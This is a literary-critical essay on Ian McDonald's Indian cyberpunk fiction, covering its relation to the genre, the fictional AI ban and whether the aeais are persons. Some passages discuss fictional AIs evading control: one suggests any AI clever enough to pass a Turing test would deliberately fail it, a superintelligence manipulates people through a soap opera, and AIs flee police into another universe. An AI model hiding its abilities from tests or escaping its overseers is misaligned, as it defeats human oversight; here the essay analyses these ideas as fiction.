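Hartland says that the stories in *Cyberabad Days* use "the established cyberpunk form to imagine a new Indian future". On this account, McDonald put Indian material into a form Americans had already developed. Other critics think the material changed the form. Gizmodo's reviewer says that technology and culture change each other in McDonald's fiction. Irenees says that McDonald "repositions cyberpunk" by moving it to a developing country, where there are no hackers, "only data-rajas".

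The data-rajas are weak evidence that the books change cyberpunk, because renaming a role doesn't change it. Programs named after Hindu gods are weak evidence too. Gibson had already put gods into the network in *Count Zero* (1986), where hackers meet what seem to be the spirits of Haitian Vodou, so a reader of cyberpunk would have recognised Nandha's Ganesha and Kali at once.

Hartland himself provides a better argument for the other side. He says that McDonald's future grows out of existing cultures, but also that it "grafts itself onto" them, which is different. A cutting grafted onto another plant's roots still bears its own fruit. If the future grows out of Indian culture, a different culture should have produced a different future. The Brahmins and the marriage market of "An Eligible Boy" meet this stricter condition, because both depend on what Indian families want from their children.

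McDonald's largest change to cyberpunk may be the addition of a water shortage. In *From world sf (via, if we must, World Sf) to world-sf*, Mark Bould says that American cyberpunk writers used computer networks to picture the flow of money around the world, but he thinks this style proved inadequate for showing the growing gap between rich and poor places. McDonald keeps the networks, but hackers can't fix the shortage. Unlike data, a river can't be in many places at once, so when Awadh dams the Ganges, Bharat runs short of water. Winter, who reads McDonald's fiction as an account of the world economy, would presumably see this as a strength. However, the shortage changes what the characters fight over, and a writer could have made the same change in a novel set in California.

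### "Sanjeev and Robotwallah"

The first story in *Cyberabad Days* is a good test of both accounts because its subject, war by remote control, is the most cyberpunk in the collection. Sanjeev worships the teenage boys who steer the robots and becomes their servant, but nobody needs the boys once peace comes.

Hartland admires how McDonald shows technology altering the boys' perception. They command whole battalions, yet "no robotwallah ever came back in a bodybag", and Hartland thinks this safety turns them into "unhinged sociopaths". This is what Person meant when he said that technology in cyberpunk cuts people off from society. The idea isn't especially Indian, since Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985) had already shown a boy winning a war by remote control, and the United States Air Force was flying armed drones over Afghanistan from bases at home before McDonald wrote the story.

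Hartland then describes the boys' base, a warehouse with cracked leather sofas and a Coke machine, and the names and clothes they copy from anime. He says that "in these details lie the real secrets" of McDonald's effectiveness, and then makes his remark about a future that grows out of existing cultures. But leather sofas, Coke and anime could belong to teenagers almost anywhere. These details are good evidence that McDonald understands teenagers, and support the first account better than the one Hartland uses them for.

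The Indian part of "Sanjeev and Robotwallah" is Sanjeev, servant to the boys who steer killer robots. *Wallah* is a Hindi ending for someone who does a particular job, such as a *chaiwallah*, who sells tea. The title therefore makes steering a robot sound like one more trade. The boys have a servant, as many Indian households do, and McDonald tells the story from his side, where Gibson would probably have told it from inside the machine. Sanjeev sees the glamour and does the chores but never gets the power, which gives the reader an original view of a familiar cyberpunk figure. Even so, a British writer could have put a servant boy in a British army camp. In this story McDonald has mostly moved the form to India, with a better choice of viewpoint than is usual.

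### Cyberpunk by Indian writers

*The Routledge Companion to Cyberpunk Culture* (2020) has a chapter on India by Banerjee. According to Texas State University, where he teaches, he argues that cyberpunk "undergoes drastic transformation" there. Western cyberpunk writers often use the cyborg, part human and part machine, as a figure of resistance. In Manjula Padmanabhan's play *Harvest*, the cyborg is a sign of Western control, because rich North Americans pay a company for the body parts of poor Indians, who get machine parts in exchange. Banerjee also finds more mythology in Indian cyberpunk, and cites *Breaking the Bow*, an anthology edited by Anil Menon and Vandana Singh that draws on the *Ramayana*.

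This is a stricter test of change than any proposed by McDonald's reviewers, because it requires the same device to end up meaning the opposite. The Krishna Cops partly meet it. In *Neuromancer*, the police who limit machines are one more authority for the hero to dodge, while in *River of Gods* the Krishna Cops also show how far American power reaches. The robotwallahs don't meet the test, since they are neither rebels nor victims while the war lasts.

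SFRA Review's *Review of Chosen Spirits/The City Inside* (2021) notes that Samit Basu's novel *Chosen Spirits* avoids the lone man fighting the system, a figure common in Western cyberpunk, and is about an upper-middle-class woman called Joey. McDonald had already done without the lone hero, and Person had noticed Western writers giving him up in the 1990s, so this can't be a peculiarly Indian improvement. Basu's protesters are more distinctive. They use kolams, the patterns that people in southern India draw on the ground outside their homes, to hide codes for finding secret demonstrations. The custom has a role in the plot, unlike the Hindi word McDonald uses for an alley.

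In *Beyond Cyberpunk Culture*, his review of the *Companion*, Chad Andrews doubted that its fifty essays describe one thing. He found that cyberpunk, which the editors claim is everywhere, had merged with so many other styles that the name no longer explains much. If he is right, critics will learn more by asking what McDonald does with a particular device, such as the AI police, than by deciding whether his books are cyberpunk.

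All these comparisons are between books in English. In an article on "global science fiction" published alongside Winter's in 2012, Istvan Csicsery-Ronay Jr. argues that the genre is still tied to the dominance of English-speaking culture, in which he includes the former British and American colonies, and that fiction has little influence unless it is written in or translated into English. Singh and Basu therefore share some of the advantage McDonald has over an author who writes only in Hindi or Bengali, though they may find it harder than he does to get published abroad. Csicsery-Ronay wants scholars to take translation more seriously. He thinks breakthroughs may come from art made for the internet, but isn't sure whether such art would offer an alternative to English or extend its reach.

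English readers easily forget earlier Indian science fiction. Hartland reports that the back cover of Singh's first collection quotes Nilanjana Roy calling her "the first Indian writer to make a serious mark in the SF world". Yet one story in the collection is Singh's tribute to Premendra Mitra, who was publishing science fiction in Bengali decades before she was born.

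## What do critics make of the AI ban and of the aeais' claim to be persons?

Scholars have written far more about McDonald's India than about his artificial intelligences. The abstracts of Banerjee's dissertation and 2016 article don't mention aeais, and Winter is mainly interested in global capital. Dan Hartland's Strange Horizons review of *Cyberabad Days* lists artificial intelligence first among McDonald's concerns, but is mostly about India and how outsiders write about it. Most discussion of the ban is in short reviews, where reviewers had room to suggest a reading but seldom to argue for it.

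### How the law works

Bharat's limit for aeais is 2.5, the level at which one passes for human 75 percent of the time. An essay in Vector (2006) on "The Little Goddess" and "The Djinn's Wife" gives a limit of 2.8 for the neighbouring state of Awadh, and describes an aeai at that level as indistinguishable from a person 95 percent of the time. If both figures are right, an aeai graded 2.7 would be legal in Awadh but illegal in Bharat. The scale measures resemblance to people, which is a poor guide to danger. A program that ran a country's power stations might talk like a machine and so fall well below either limit.

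When Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts, every aeai above 2.8 immediately becomes illegal there. The generation threes, which are far above any limit, take refuge in Bharat's data-havens. This is puzzling, because Bharat has its own Krishna Cops and apparently a lower limit. Shenoy writes as though the Acts already apply in Bharat, while Irenees calls it "a final holdout" without saying against what. Both could be right, since a country can have strict rules and still have many places to hide.

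The reviewers say little about why the two governments behave as they do, but the plot suggests some motives. Awadh is about to fight a war and would benefit from American goodwill. Bharat makes money from clever programs, both in its soap operas and in an encryption industry that has overtaken California's.

Shenoy notes that the aeais Nandha uses to excommunicate others are more powerful than the ones he hunts, so his ministry uses technology that it forbids to everyone else. The generation threes are harder to target because their minds are spread across the global network, and he has no single machine to shoot.

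McDonald has an aeai point out another weakness in the system. The star of *Town & Country* tells the reporter Najia Askarzadah that any aeai clever enough to pass a Turing test "is smart enough to know to fail it". Shenoy says Najia misses the importance of this remark. It ought to worry the Krishna Cops, because it means their test catches only aeais that are too honest or too careless to hide their abilities. A low grade therefore doesn't prove that an aeai is harmless, and an official who understood this would have to suspect all of them.

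### A law from Washington

The ban can be read as a question of sovereignty, with a powerful country setting the rules for poorer ones. Open's reviewer comes closest to this reading, but only in a phrase, calling the government about to sign the treaty a "US-stooge government". The reviewer applies the phrase to Bharat, which is probably a slip. Vector's essay states that Awadh signs the treaty, and the heroine of "The Little Goddess" smuggles aeais out of Awadh and into Bharat, which makes more sense if they are fleeing the ban.

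Otherwise the reading rests on the books themselves, which support it well. Americans write the law and Indian police enforce it. If Bharat gave up its best aeais, it would lose an advantage over California, which would benefit from having one less rival. McDonald also shows how the law affects individuals who have no say in it. Vector points out that when Awadh signs, the dancer's husband in "The Djinn's Wife" becomes "an instant rogue" and the little goddess "an instant fugitive".

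But knowing who made a law doesn't tell us whether it is good, as the British ban on sati shows. Some reasons to fear the generation threes have nothing to do with America. In a 2007 review of the novel for the libertarian newsletter *Prometheus*, Anders Monsen says they are as indifferent to human concerns as humans are to ants. According to Vector's essay, *Town & Country* and all its players turn out to be parts of one superintelligent aeai, which uses them to study how people make stories out of their lives. An Indian minister who disliked the United States might still object to a machine studying the whole country through its favourite programme.

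Bharat escapes some American control by sheltering the aeais, but it does not become independent, because they are far cleverer than its government and have plans of their own.

### Gods, avatars and the god gun

Mark Teppo reads the novel in religious terms in his Strange Horizons review. He borrows from Mircea Eliade, a historian of religion, the idea of a point where the sacred breaks into the ordinary world, which Teppo calls an epiphany and Eliade called a "hierophany". He compares the characters to pilgrims who bathe in the Ganges to wash away their sins. Each is transformed in some way, and when the rains come, they find ways to rescue themselves. The exception is Nandha, whom Teppo calls "the non-believer in a Bollywood world". Nandha works with gods every day and is hunting something sacred, but he sees only a threat.

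Many of McDonald's details fit this reading. Of the part titles that Shenoy cites, *Sat Chid Ekam Brahma* means roughly "being, consciousness, the one Brahman", and *Tandava Nritya* is the dance in which Shiva destroys the world. One major Hindu school teaches that all minds are Brahman, and a generation three aeai loosely resembles this in machine form, with one consciousness across many nodes. Nandha's avatars fit both the word's older meaning, a god's descent to earth, and its much later one, a figure on a screen.

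"Excommunication" fits less well, since a church can excommunicate only its members, not a god. The officials who chose the word were therefore speaking of an aeai as a member of the community who had broken its rules, which is closer to a person than to a god.

What the divine names imply also depends on who chose them. Irenees says that the aeais name themselves after Hindu deities, and the most powerful of them does call itself Brahman, which sounds like a claim to be divine. But Nandha's Ganesha and Kali are police equipment, and the police may use the names as Indian shopkeepers do when they name sweet shops after gods, without claiming that the sweets are holy.

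The passage Teppo quotes from the novel is a bigger problem for his reading. An aeai has shown Najia suppressed memories of her childhood, and she decides that it acted out of curiosity. She thinks of it as "a djinn made of stories" that wanted something it hadn't invented. The idea is moving, but a god that needs a reporter's childhood to find out what is real has limited powers. The aeai's curiosity and loneliness are better evidence that it is a person. Its power might explain why people would worship it, but doesn't settle whether Nandha would be wrong to destroy it.

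The religious reading works best for "The Little Goddess". The story ends with five powerful aeais in the former goddess's head, which Open's reviewer says "finally, actually" makes her a living goddess. Vector's essay adds a less mystical explanation, that she is unusually well prepared to share her head with the aeais because she has already shared it with a goddess. To endure being worshipped, she had learned to keep her own self apart from the goddess, to the point of developing a dissociative disorder, and the story depends on the difference between a disorder and an adaptation.

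### "The Djinn's Wife"

Teppo also asks whether aeais are persons. One of them tells Najia "I am made of memory" and asks how that makes it different from her. John Locke argued something similar in the 1690s, when he said that someone remains the same person by being conscious of their own past, but he took it for granted that they were a thinking being. An archive is made of memory too, and Teppo wonders whether India itself might be "alive" because of its wealth of memory, which suggests that memory is too loose a standard for personhood.

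In McDonald's India, an aeai is illegal if it can pass for human. People usually treat that ability as evidence that a machine has a mind, so the same evidence that supports an aeai's claim to be a person also strengthens the legal case for destroying it.

In "The Djinn's Wife", McDonald approaches the question of personhood through marriage. Esha, a dancer in Delhi, meets A. J. Rao, an aeai diplomat who is also a player in *Town & Country*. They court, find an unorthodox way to make love, and have the wedding of the season. The wedding treats Rao as a person who can keep or break a promise. An elderly relative objects, telling Esha that it is "like marrying a Muslim, or even a Christian", and that Rao is "not a real person".

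Vector's essay cites this remark as proof that Indian culture already has ways of dealing with such a marriage. The remark is also a muddled insult. Indian families have argued for generations about marrying Muslims and Christians. The relative means to shut Rao out, but by comparing him to them she puts him among human beings she disapproves of.

Then Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts. Rao is rated above 2.8, so he becomes a rogue overnight, though he has done nothing new. A human diplomat who fell out of favour would be dismissed or sent home, but Rao faces destruction. Esha's friends and the gossip columns may have accepted him as a husband, but this doesn't protect him once the government classifies him by his rating.

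Vector's essay suggests that McDonald largely sides with the marriage. It says that the couple is doomed partly by a resistance to change, and that the heroines of both stories do well or badly depending on how willing they are to integrate with the aeais around them. On this view, the law gives official form to the same prejudice that the relative shows.

However, readers of the novel have reason to be suspicious of Rao. They know that the players in *Town & Country* belong to a larger aeai that is studying human stories, and a famous dancer's marriage would be a good one to study. Vector leaves open how far the romance is stage-managed. If it is, Esha has become part of an experiment without her consent. Rao might also be sincere and still not be a separate individual, in which case it is hard to say whom she has married.

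McDonald tells the story in a way that keeps readers from settling this. A human narrator recounts it second-hand, in the style of a legend or a soap opera, and warns at the start that djinns have "whims quite alien to humans". Rao never narrates. The story makes a convincing case that the law wrongs Esha by outlawing her husband. Whether the law also wrongs Rao depends on whether he has feelings and wishes of his own, which readers can judge only from his behaviour.

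### Aj and the escape of the generation threes

Aj is a harder case for the law than Rao because she has a human body. The generation threes are responsible for her mind, and Vector's essay describes both her and the soap opera as tools they use to try to understand humanity. Shenoy compares her to Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, who discovers that he can bend the world the machines have built. Unlike Neo, a human being who escapes from machines, Aj gets her powers from them.

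Thomas Lull feels compelled to protect Aj before he knows where her mind came from. If he is right to do so, it is hard to see why finding out should change his duty. She is frightened and curious, and she wants to know who her parents are. To Nandha she is an illegal aeai, but he cannot excommunicate her without killing a young woman. This is the strongest argument against the ban in either book. It is drawn from the novel alone, because the reviewers who discuss Aj are mostly interested in her powers.

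The argument also counts against the aeais. If Aj is a person, they have made a person to use as an instrument and left her to search for a family that can't explain what she is, which is much the same thing they accuse human beings of doing.

A reader who commented on Vector's essay thought the little goddess was simply Aj again, put together from leftover pieces of the novel. The essayist replied that she was a variation on a theme. The difference between the two girls supports the essayist's view. The little goddess is undoubtedly a person, since she lived a human life for years before any aeai entered her head. The law still makes her a fugitive, because the police can't reach the aeais without going through her.

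At the end of *River of Gods* the generation threes escape into another universe. They get there through the work of Vishram Ray's power company, which has been trying to draw energy from that universe. Vishram, a comedian who inherited his share of the company, has by then made a bargain with what Monsen calls "a cybergod, or cyberdevil". Teppo describes the whole plot as a canvas on which the gods "chart their own salvation". Monsen sees it as more like a slave escape. He says the aeais are "enslaved by their creators" but regard themselves as self-created, and therefore free of human constraints.

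Monsen enjoyed the novel but thought the aeais' behaviour was its weakness. The novel makes much of the theory that aeais won't think like people, he argues, yet in the end they behave just as people would, or like the gods and monsters of mythology, which people modelled on themselves. He adds that Justina Robson had already freed her artificial minds by the same means in *Silver Screen*. If he is right, the aeais seem like persons because McDonald wrote them that way, and the novel is poor evidence of what a real artificial mind would want.

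This is a fair criticism of McDonald's imagination, but a weaker objection to the personhood reading. Readers can ask how people ought to treat beings like these without believing that real machines will resemble them. Wanting to stay alive also isn't unique to humans, since any hunted animal wants it too.

The escape itself is a more serious problem, because the generation threes leave before anyone in the novel has to decide whether people could share a country with them. They don't win the right to live in Bharat, and the Krishna Cops don't defeat them. Only the most powerful aeais can escape this way, and Rao, who was married in Delhi and worked there, wasn't one of them.
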